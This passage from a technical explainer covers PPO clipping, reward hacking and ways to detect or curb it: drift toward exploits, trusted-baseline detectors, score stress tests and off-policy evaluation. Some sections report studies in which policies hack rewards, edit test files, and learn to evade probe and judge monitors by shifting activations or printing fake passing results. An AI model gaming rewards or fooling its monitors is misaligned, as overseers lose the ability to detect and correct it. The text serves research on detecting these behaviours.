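Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that trained InstructGPT, discourages large changes to the policy within each round of training. This helps keep training stable, but PPO measures change from a new starting point each round, so a policy can drift a long way in small steps. A rare exploit can become common without any single update looking unusual.

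### One round of training

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO so that one batch of data could serve for several updates. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy, which becomes the "old policy" for this round, produces a batch of outputs, and the reward model or checker scores them.
2. The algorithm gives each action an advantage, A, which estimates how much better the action did than expected.
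3. It goes through the batch several times in small portions and adjusts the policy after each portion.
4. The adjusted policy replaces the old policy, and the next round starts with new data.

For a language model, an action is usually one token. In the original algorithm, a second network predicts the expected reward. A popular variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), instead samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 4 of 16 answers to a maths problem earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token in a wrong answer gets −0.58.

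After the first adjustment, the batch is slightly out of date, because the policy has changed since producing it. The probability ratio corrects for this:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

Here a is the token, and s is the prompt plus the answer so far. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose a token, that token counts double in the average. The average of ρA over the batch estimates the gain from switching to the new policy, but the estimate is reliable only while the two policies are similar. Schulman and colleagues report that repeated updates on the same batch, with no limit on how much the policy could change, often damaged the policy.

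An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), capped the KL divergence between the old and new policies in each round, which required costly calculations. PPO uses a simpler objective:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

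Suppose a token has an advantage of 2 and its ratio has reached 1.5. The unclipped term is 3 and the clipped term is 2.4, so the formula takes 2.4. Raising the ratio further would not change this value, so the gradient is zero. If the advantage were −2, the terms would be −3 and −2.4. The formula would take −3, and the gradient would still lower the token's probability. With a band of 0.2, the possible cases are:

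| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |

Nothing in this rule checks whether the reward is right, so PPO reinforces an overrated exploit just as it would a good answer.

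### Small steps that add up

Suppose the toy assistant treats each answer as a single action and the band of 0.2 holds strictly. The exploit answer, which starts at 0.1%, can then become 1.2 times as common in every round. After 30 rounds its probability is

$$0.001 \times 1.2^{30} \approx 0.24$$

On the training path described earlier, over-optimisation begins when exploits reach 6%. At this rate of growth, they would pass that level in round 23. If the other answers shrink in proportion, each round moves the policy at most 0.005 nats from the old policy, but by round 30 the policy is about 1.1 nats from the reference policy.

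With a band of 0.1, the exploit would take about 57 rounds to reach the same point. A narrower band therefore mostly delays the exploit, which is useful if someone checks the true reward in the meantime.

Language models can drift faster than this, because the band applies to each token separately and the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios. If each token in a 20-token exploit becomes 1.2 times as likely, the whole answer becomes 38 times as likely. Its probability could rise from 0.1% to 3.8% in one round with every token still inside the band.

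None of the studies discussed here varies the clip range while training on an exploitable reward and measuring the true reward separately. Schulman and colleagues varied it on seven simulated robotics tasks. The average score, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, was 0.76 for a clip range of 0.1, 0.82 for 0.2 and 0.70 for 0.3. With neither clipping nor a KL penalty, the average was −0.39 because of a very low score on one task. But Schulman and colleagues used the simulator's reward for both training and evaluation, so these scores cannot reveal reward hacking. The closest evidence is Gao and colleagues' impression, mentioned earlier, that PPO's limit on updates reduced over-optimisation.

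### Ratios outside the band

The band is not a strict limit. Clipping stops a token's own term in the objective from pushing the token further out of the band, but the token's probability can still change for other reasons.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that every ratio equals 1 at the start of a round, so clipping does not affect the first update. A large first update can move the ratios far outside the band. When they trained a simulated humanoid to walk, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed low.

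Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found probability ratios above 4 on almost all their simulated tasks, even though the upper clipping limit was 1.2. Once an action's ratio is outside the clipping range, its own gradient is zero, but updates for other actions change the same network and can push the ratio further out. The condition for this held in 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task.

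Outputs missing from the batch do not appear in the objective. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible tokens. The sampled token's probability falls from 85% to 82%, a ratio of 0.96, so clipping does not apply. Another token falls from 15% to 7%, and the other two rise from zero to 6.4% and 4.6%. Wang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the old and new policies can be infinite while the sampled action's ratio stays inside the band.

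Most small batches contain no examples of a rare exploit. In those rounds PPO does not reinforce the exploit directly, but updates from other samples can still change its probability, and clipping does not limit that change.

Researchers disagree about how much clipping contributes to PPO's success. Engstrom and colleagues compared standard PPO with a version that had no clipping, in three simulated walking and hopping tasks:

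| Task | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,292 | 2,867 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,371 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 831 |

They conclude that clipping often matters no more than implementation details such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. However, they searched for the best combination of these details for the unclipped version but kept the usual ones for standard PPO.

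Wang and colleagues argue that clipping is essential for stability, even though it does not strictly keep the ratio within the clipping range. They propose reversing the gradient outside that range to pull the policy back. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) does something similar with a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from 1.

### Rare tokens and wider bands

A fixed clipping band limits the relative change in a token's probability, so a common token can gain much more probability than a rare one. With a band of 0.2, a token at 80% can gain 16 percentage points in a round, but a token at 1% can gain only 0.2 percentage points.

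*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a flaw, because a rare token may be the start of a better solution. It also cites earlier work showing that ordinary clipping reduces a policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. As entropy falls, the policy's answers become less varied and it explores less.

One common response is to raise only the upper limit. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe for language models, lets ratios range from 0.8 to 1.28. According to Li and colleagues, other researchers found that a higher upper limit delays the loss of entropy but often leads to a collapse in performance later. A higher limit would also speed up a rare exploit. At 1.28 per round, the toy exploit would become about as likely after 22 rounds as it does after 30 at 1.2.

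Other recent methods replace the fixed ratio limit. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, explain why with two examples. A token that rises from 0.001% to 0.1% has a ratio of 100, although hardly any probability has moved. A fall from 99% to 80% moves almost a fifth of the probability, but its ratio of 0.81 is inside the usual band. Their method therefore limits the absolute change in a token's probability and pulls the policy back if the change exceeds that limit. BandPO instead calculates a separate band for each token from a limit on the divergence between the old and new policies.

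Both papers report better training than with ordinary clipping, but their methods let the probabilities of rare outputs grow far more. The table shows the highest probability an output could reach in one round if each limit held strictly. Yao and colleagues use the 20-point limit to illustrate DPPO, the method theirs builds on. The KL limit is an example from Li and colleagues, with the divergence measured as in TRPO.

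| Limit on one round | Starting at 0.1% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 1.2 | 0.12% | 96% |
| Ratio of 1.28 | 0.13% | 100% |
| BandPO, KL of 0.1 nats | 10% | 93.5% |
| Change of 20 percentage points | 20.1% | 100% |

The chi-squared penalty described earlier does the opposite, since it is harshest on rare outputs that become common. Yao and colleagues show that the penalty in *Simple Policy Optimization* is a form of chi-squared, weighted by the size of the advantage. They criticise it for being too sensitive to rare tokens. Like clipping, this penalty measures change from the old policy, not from a fixed reference policy.

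The better choice probably depends on the type of reward. With an exact checker, a rare answer that scores well is likely a discovery, but with a learned reward model it is more likely an exploit.

### Gains from random rewards

Since clipping treats common and rare tokens differently, it might also teach a policy something that is not in the reward. A 2025 result started a dispute over whether it does. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained on correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on problems from AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics contest.

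Random rewards carry no information about the answers, so the increases and decreases they cause in a token's probability should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues nevertheless reported gains from training on random rewards, which they attributed to clipping. The upper limit allows larger increases in probability for tokens that are already common, so training could strengthen the model's existing habits. One of these was reasoning in the style of computer code, which may work well on the test problems.

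Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation and argue that contamination can't account for all the gains. When they trained the same Qwen model on random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. For settings like theirs, they calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times larger than clipping's correction to it. This comparison is not decisive, because the signal from random rewards cancels out over many updates, while a small, consistent bias adds up. Their stronger evidence is that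 the model often improved when they turned clipping off and could get worse when they left it on.

Clipping did have other effects in these experiments. The policy's entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Clipping also kept training from collapsing. Without it, the accuracy of a Llama model that had been trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, the model also improved when trained on random rewards.

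Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most answers are already correct. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not make similar gains. But their calculation explains only why strong models train more steadily. It doesn't explain why they improve, because the average push towards correct answers under random rewards is zero for every model. Their Llama result doesn't rule out contamination either, since they say the models that their Llama model derives from also showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

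*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It also warns that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. An engineer who uses such a benchmark to check for reward hacking could therefore see scores rise even when the reward is meaningless.

### Clip fraction and ratio statistics

The clip fraction is the share of tokens for which clipping is active. Engineers can track it during training, but its level means little unless they know which method produced it. Chen and colleagues say it is usually below 1% in GRPO training. Su and colleagues measured about 0.02% with ordinary clipping and about 15% with a method that clips whole sequences. Their own method, which also discards tokens where the policy's entropy changes by more than 5%, clipped about 20%, but it trained more steadily than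 ordinary clipping and did better on most benchmarks.

A sudden change in the clip fraction within one run is more informative. A jump probably means that the updates have become too large for the data, perhaps because the learning rate is too high or the algorithm makes too many passes over each batch.

The ratios can reveal other problems. They should all equal 1 before the first update of a round. Yao and colleagues note that engineers often use different software to generate answers and to train the model, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities. If the ratios differ from 1 at the start of a round, the likely causes are this mismatch or data from an older version of the policy.

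As the round continues, the average ratio ρ over the old policy's outputs should stay close to 1. The average of (ρ − 1)² estimates the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies. If a few tokens have very large ratios, those tokens largely determine the estimate of the new policy's performance. The same problem arises in off-policy evaluation, where analysts often cap the ratios.

None of these statistics would reveal the slow exploit in the toy example. The exploit would become 237 times as common over 30 rounds, yet no ratio would go above 1.2 and the clip fraction could stay at zero. An operator could detect this drift by comparing the policy with a fixed reference policy, even when training uses no KL penalty. Running the reference model on a sample of answers every few rounds would take much less compute than running it on every answer. The sample would need to include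 some exploits, and someone would still have to read the answers to find out whether the change was an improvement.

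## Can comparison with a trusted baseline reveal the drift?

An operator can look for drift by keeping a policy that people have checked, running the new one, and measuring at each step how differently the two would act. In simulator tests from 2022, however, a large difference did not reliably indicate harm. Operators can also test the scoring system by changing an answer in ways that should not affect its score, or compare groups of real users in an A/B test.

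### Sudden failures in larger models

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how reward hacking changes as policies become more capable. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulators, trained policies of different sizes on each proxy, and measured the true reward. The simulators cover road traffic, blood glucose control, the Atari game River Raid, and a pandemic based on data from Austin, Texas. Some proxies give the right goals the wrong weights, some replace a goal with a different measure, and one measures the right thing in only part of the road network.

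| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | – |
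| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| River Raid | Penalty for shooting added | No | – |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator. In four of the nine tasks, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, while the proxy reward rose. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition because the policy's behaviour changes qualitatively at that point.

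Their main example resembles the traffic task described earlier, with average speed as the proxy for short commutes. Small networks learned to merge their car from the slip road, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and never merged.

An example with invented numbers shows why stopping a car can earn more reward. Suppose 20 cars each have 2 km to drive. If the last car merges, all 20 average 20 metres per second and take 100 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 25 metres per second and take 80 seconds, while the stopped car takes 1,000 seconds. Average speed while it is stopped rises from 20 to 23.75 metres per second, but the average commute lengthens from 100 to 126 seconds.

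In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the proxy reward was high. But the early restrictions came when the public could see little sign of infection, which made them politically damaging.

The deterioration was gradual on the glucose task. Larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the patient's health risk (the proxy) but raised the total cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units.

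In River Raid, longer training on the smooth-movement proxy eventually lowered the true reward, although larger networks did not. Every proxy except average speed in the merging task correlated positively with the true reward, even on the behaviour of trained policies.

Phase transitions make monitoring harder because trends from smaller models give little warning of them. But the experiments mostly compare separately trained networks of different sizes, so they do not show how much warning an operator would have during a single training run.

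### The detection benchmark

Pan and colleagues then asked whether a detector could find the bad policies without seeing the true reward. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, has four traffic tasks and one pandemic task. Each task comes with a trusted policy that people have verified as acceptable, though not the best possible. The trusted policies are small or medium-sized networks, because those earned a reasonable true reward without hacking the proxy.

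One of the researchers labelled the other policies acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, and left out ambiguous cases. A "problematic" policy therefore did badly relative to the others, but it may not have done worse than the trusted policy.

The detectors work in four steps:

1. Run the unknown policy, 5 times in traffic and 32 times in the pandemic.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the pandemic, take the situation that the unknown policy has reached and calculate both policies' action probabilities there.
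3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Combine the distances into one score for the policy, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

For step 3, Pan and colleagues used two distances. With P and Q for the two policies' action probabilities and M for the average of P and Q, these are

$$\text{JSD}(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|M)$$

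$$\text{Hellinger}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \int \left(\sqrt{dP} - \sqrt{dQ}\right)^2$$

Unlike KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) and the Hellinger distance are symmetric and bounded. JSD is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and the Hellinger distance is at most 1.

In the pandemic task, a policy can tighten restrictions, relax them or leave them alone. Suppose that on some day the trusted policy would choose these with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, and the unknown policy with 60%, 10% and 30%. The JSD is then 0.16 nats and the Hellinger distance 0.17.

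Pan and colleagues judged the detectors mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50% on average.

| Task | Policies | Problematic | Mean JSD | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
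|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed in one area | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed for commuting time | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Mean JSD did well on the bottleneck task, where lanes narrow from four to one, but was no better than guessing on the pandemic task or the motorway example above.

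These percentages rest on few policies. The bottleneck task has 9 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones, which makes 27 pairs. Mean JSD ranked 24 of those pairs correctly. A detector that ordered the 12 policies at random would do at least that well about 3% of the time. It would reach the 81.0% on the first task about 9% of the time.

The benchmark's second measure, the F-1 score, is even less encouraging. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) and recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). Pan and colleagues report the best F-1 score over all thresholds. The first column of figures below gives the F-1 score for flagging every policy, which they do not report.

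| Task | Flag every policy | Mean JSD | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merge, speed in one area | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.720 |
| Merge, speed for commuting time | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.842 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.923 |

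No detector beat flagging everything on the first task. The range of Hellinger distances beat it on only two of the five tasks, where it had the best results of any detector. But an operator would need to know the true rewards to choose the right detector for each task.

### Why distance is a poor guide to harm

A distance measures how much behaviour has changed, whether for better or worse. The trusted policy is only acceptable, so any better policy must sometimes act differently from it. Suppose a trusted assistant gives good answers half the time and poor answers the other half. A new policy that gives only good answers is as far from it as one that gives only poor answers. As in Moya and colleagues' two worlds, a detector given only the policies cannot tell an improvement from a hack.

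Averaging can also hide a serious change. Suppose a policy agrees with the trusted one on 195 of 200 days and disagrees completely on the other five. Its mean JSD is 0.017 nats. A policy that differs harmlessly by 0.05 nats every day has a mean about three times as high. The range is 0.69 for the first policy and zero for the second, so it ranks them correctly. This may be why the range did so much better than the mean in the pandemic task, where the harm came from imposing restrictions early. But a single harmless disagreement can also produce a large range.

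Other harmful changes, like the slightly higher risk of breaking a machine in the earlier example, are small at every step, so neither the mean nor the range looks unusual. An operator would have to compare occupancy measures to detect them.

The trusted policy may also be a poor guide in unfamiliar situations. Pan and colleagues' detectors compare its actions with the unknown policy's in situations that the unknown policy has reached. If the trusted policy would never have reached those situations, people have probably not checked how it behaves in them, and a different action may be correct.

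### From simulators to language models

Later researchers, including Laidlaw and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, used the same kinds of simulator to test penalties that prevent drift. Their insulin task reverses the glucose task above, so that the proxy prioritises cost. Comparing situations worked well as a penalty in those tests and might also detect drift better, but the penalty results do not establish that.

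Wang and colleagues argue that detecting anomalies from the situations a policy visits is not enough for today's language models. They think reward hacking has moved from obvious surface patterns to strategies inside the model, so detectors must analyse the meaning of outputs and the model's internal activations. Comparing token probabilities has a similar weakness, because a change of style can alter hundreds of probabilities without changing the content, while adding the word "not" can reverse an answer's meaning.

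More recent benchmarks therefore examine what language models produce. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where they could hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. It compared three detectors: tests hidden from the agent, a language model judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little.

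In *EvilGenie*, people reviewed every solution that any detector flagged, so each method has a human-verified false positive rate. The paper assumes that all unflagged solutions were honest, so its count of hacks is a lower bound. Some hacks failed even the visible tests, so an operator who inspects only successful programs will miss them.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids the need for a judge by planting opportunities to cheat in text-based games. A program can then check with certainty whether a model has used one. The check covers only the planted hacks, and a model might find others.

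### Testing the score instead of the policy

An evaluator stress test changes the form of an output but not its substance, and scores it again. If the score falls a lot, it probably depended on presentation. For an answer y with K rewritten versions y₁ to y_K, the test can measure the drop as

$$\Delta(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x,y_k)$$

Suppose a judge gives 9 out of 10 to a program that contains confident comments and prints a message that all its tests have passed. With the comments and the message removed, the program gets 3. The code still does the same work, so the other 6 points came from presentation.

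The baseline in this kind of test is another version of the same answer, whereas the reward rescaling described earlier subtracts the score of a separate reference answer. The test needs no trusted policy. It also avoids one weakness of distance measures, because an answer whose substance has improved should keep its higher score when its form changes.

*MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing language models used as judges, describes several related methods. The FBI benchmark makes an answer worse and checks whether the judge detects it. CALM alters the answer or the judge's instructions to measure known biases, JudgeSense rewords the judge's prompt, and reWordBench applies similar changes to the inputs of reward models. For each of its own changes, *MAWILE* specifies where the change applies, whether and how the verdict should change, and what checks the altered text needs.

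Those checks matter because a paraphrase can accidentally change the substance. If it drops an important qualification, for instance, the score should fall, and treating that fall as a sign of reward hacking would be a false alarm. The test also misses hacks in which the content itself is wrong, since a confident falsehood will probably score just as highly after a paraphrase.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall from an experiment that combined six detectors. A later version of the paper gives the same figures for a stress test, but none of the six detectors alters an output and scores it again, as a stress test does, so the figures are not evidence that stress tests work.

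Experts labelled 21.3% of the 2,156 test episodes as reward hacking. The reported precision and recall imply that the system flagged about 375 of the 459 hacks and about 103 of the 1,697 normal episodes, a false positive rate of 6%. If only 1% of episodes were hacks, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 12%, so about seven out of eight alarms would be false.

The two most useful detectors in this study compare the proxy reward with the true reward. Removing either one lowered the F-1 score from 0.80 to about 0.76, while removing any other lowered it by 0.013 at most. An operator who could not measure the true reward could use neither. The study also tested a neural network that learned what normal episodes look like and flagged those it could not reproduce well. This method is closer to comparison with a trusted baseline, and its F-1 score was 0.70.

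### Penalise, discard or stop

When a monitor flags an output during training, engineers can discard the output, subtract a penalty from its reward, or stop the run. Pan and colleagues suggested including a detector in the training objective, but warned that training would then optimise the policy against the detector.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested penalties and discarding on a 4-billion-parameter language model. In the main task, the model could cheat on programming problems by overwriting the tests. One kind of monitor was a second language model acting as judge, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

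In most runs with a simple penalty, the model still learned to cheat. Against the probe, it first used hacks that the probe already missed, and later its activations shifted in ways that evaded detection. Against the judge, it added explanations and printed test results that made the cheating look legitimate. A stress test that removed this material might have exposed the problem, but Wong and colleagues did not try one.

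A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Simulated monitors that made random errors did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate, because random errors leave no pattern for the policy to learn.

The GRPO calculation described earlier shows how a pattern of errors can do damage. Suppose a model answers a problem 16 times. Four answers are hacks that receive a reward of 1, and the other 12 are honest but wrong and receive 0. The monitor flags three of the hacks and misses the fourth. The table shows the advantages, which determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer.

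| Response | Flagged hacks | Missed hack | Honest wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 1 | −0.26 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| Penalty of 2 | −1.81 | +2.32 | +0.26 |
| Discard | none | +3.46 | −0.29 |

Whichever way flagged answers are handled, the missed hack gets a larger advantage than it would without a monitor, because it is now the only answer with a positive reward. If the monitor always misses the same kind of hack, training will concentrate on that kind. Discarding flagged answers removes the push away from them, so the policy gets less information about what the monitor detects, but training still rewards the missed hack.

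In the experiments, stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but created more pressure to evade the monitor. In some runs with heavy penalties, the model ended up giving almost no correct answers, while weak or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking. Discarding flagged answers stopped the model from shifting its activations to avoid the probe, but the model could still use hacks that the probe had missed from the start. When the judge was the monitor, discarding flagged answers worked no better than penalising them.

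Wong and colleagues recommend discarding flagged responses when the monitor is a probe. They also recommend stronger judges, easier training problems, and thresholds low enough to catch most hacks, even though low thresholds cause more false alarms. With such changes, a judge reduced hacking in a medical chat task to the level seen in training without the loophole, and fully suppressed it in a biography-writing task. The probe worked well in the medical task but much less well in the biography task. The researchers knew the loopholes in advance, which engineers often do not, and no method in the study eliminated hacking without some loss of performance.

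A monitor that only stops the run stays out of the reward, so the policy gets no training signal to evade it. *EvalStop* proposes stopping runs automatically on shared training platforms. The system ends a job after a set number of consecutive falls in a separate evaluation score, keeps the best version of the policy and frees the processors for other work. Its tests used a simulator that mixed reward-hacking runs with healthy ones.

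The number of consecutive falls that triggers a stop has to be high enough to allow for noise. If the true performance is flat and each evaluation has independent random error, any four consecutive scores have a 1 in 24 chance of falling each time. A run with 20 evaluations has 17 overlapping sets of four, so a false stop is quite likely. Requiring five consecutive falls cuts the risk to about 2%, but training continues for longer after a real decline begins. The evaluation must also track the true reward, since a score with the same fault as the proxy would keep rising.

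## What can logged data say about a policy that did not produce it?

A comparison with a trusted baseline requires running the new policy, which is risky if the policy decides a patient's treatment or what millions of people see. Off-policy evaluation uses the records of an earlier policy, called the logging policy, to estimate how the new one would perform. The estimates can be accurate when the two policies behave similarly, but they are least reliable when training has made a rare output common, as it does when the new policy learns an exploit that the logging policy rarely used.

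### Reweighting the log

A log contains prompts, the answers given and the rewards they received, but not the rewards other answers would have received. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) gives the example of online advertising, where a company learns whether people clicked on the ads it showed, but not whether they would have clicked on other ads.

The direct method estimates a new policy's reward by training a model to predict rewards and averaging its predictions over the policy's answers. If that model is the reward model used to train the policy, the estimate is just the proxy reward again.

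Importance weighting uses the recorded rewards instead. It weights each logged answer by the same probability ratio as PPO, with the logging policy in place of the old policy:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y_i|x_i)}$$

On average the estimate is exactly right, provided that the logging policy sometimes gives every answer the new policy gives.

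Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, applied this method to ad placement on the search engine Bing. One question was how many clicks an average page would have received if a different model had scored the ads. Users' queries and their reactions to the ads follow the same probabilities under both models, so these probabilities cancel out of the weight, and the analyst only needs to know how likely each model was to produce the logged scores. But the logging system has to choose partly at random, because choices it never makes don't appear in the data and so can't be reweighted.

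### A log of 1,000 answers

Suppose the toy assistant's reference policy has produced a log of 1,000 answers. As before, that policy gives 49.95% good answers, 49.95% poor ones and 0.1% exploits. Training then produces a policy that gives exploits half the time and good answers the other half. The new policy's true reward is 0.5, almost the same as the reference policy's, but its proxy reward has risen from 0.51 to 3.5. The weights are about 1 for a good answer, 0 for a poor one and 500 for an exploit.

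The log should contain one exploit on average, but the actual number varies, and there is an 8% chance of three or more. The table shows the estimates for a log with 500 good answers and both rewards recorded.

| | No exploits | One exploit | Two exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 37% | 37% | 18% |
| Average weight | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Estimated exploit rate (actual: 50%) | 0% | 50% | 100% |
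| Estimated proxy reward (actual: 3.5) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Estimated true reward (actual: 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The estimates of the exploit rate and the proxy reward are right on average, but an estimate from a single log can be badly wrong. The estimate of the true reward is accurate for every log only because an exploit is worth exactly 0, so a log with no exploits in it still gives the right estimate. If we subtracted 1 from every reward, the actual value would be −0.5, but a log without exploits would give an estimate of 0, the score of a policy that gives only good answers.

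### Self-normalised and capped weights

Self-normalisation removes this dependence on where zero lies by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Adding a constant to every reward now raises the estimate by the same constant. For the three logs in the table, the self-normalised estimates of the true reward are 1.00, 0.50 and 0.33. When a log contains no exploits, the estimator works as if the new policy gave only good answers.

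Importance weighting can be adjusted by subtracting a constant b from every reward before weighting, then adding it back. Plain importance weighting has b = 0, and it was already known that self-normalisation sets b to the estimate itself. The thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the value of b that minimises the variance. In simulated recommendation tasks, this gave smaller errors than self-normalised or doubly robust estimates (explained below). For the toy assistant, if the log contains an exploit, the best b is close to zero and the estimate is 0.50. If the log contains no exploit, the best b calculated from it and the estimate are both 1.

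Analysts often cap the weights to stop a few answers from dominating the result. With a cap of 10, an exploit counts as 10 answers instead of 500. On average, the estimated exploit rate is 1% instead of 50%, and the self-normalised estimate of true reward is 0.98 instead of 0.5. The cap also makes the error harder to notice, because the estimate of true reward now varies little between logs. It is 1.00 for a log with no exploits, 0.98 with one and 0.96 with two.

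Bottou and colleagues use a version that shows how much the cap has removed. They set every weight above a limit to zero and calculate the average of the remaining weights, W, which estimates how much of the new policy's behaviour the log covers adequately. If all rewards lie between 0 and M, then apart from sampling error the true value V satisfies

$$\hat V_{\text{clipped}} \le V \le \hat V_{\text{clipped}} + M(1 - W)$$

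With a limit of 10, W is 0.5 for the toy assistant. The true reward must therefore lie between 0.5 and 1, and the exploit rate between 0% and 50%. These ranges are wide, but each contains the actual value.

Bottou and colleagues separate this uncertainty from sampling error because the two call for different responses. An operator can reduce sampling error by collecting more of the same kind of data, but should respond to poor coverage by changing how the system collects data, for example by randomising more. In the toy example, poor coverage leaves a range of 0.5, while sampling error adds only about 0.03 in either direction.

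### Combining weights with predicted rewards

Doubly robust estimation starts from the direct method and uses the log to correct its errors. If r̂(x, y) is the predicted reward of an answer and r̂(x, π) is the average prediction over the new policy's answers, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat r(x_i, \pi) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i, y_i)\big)\Big]$$

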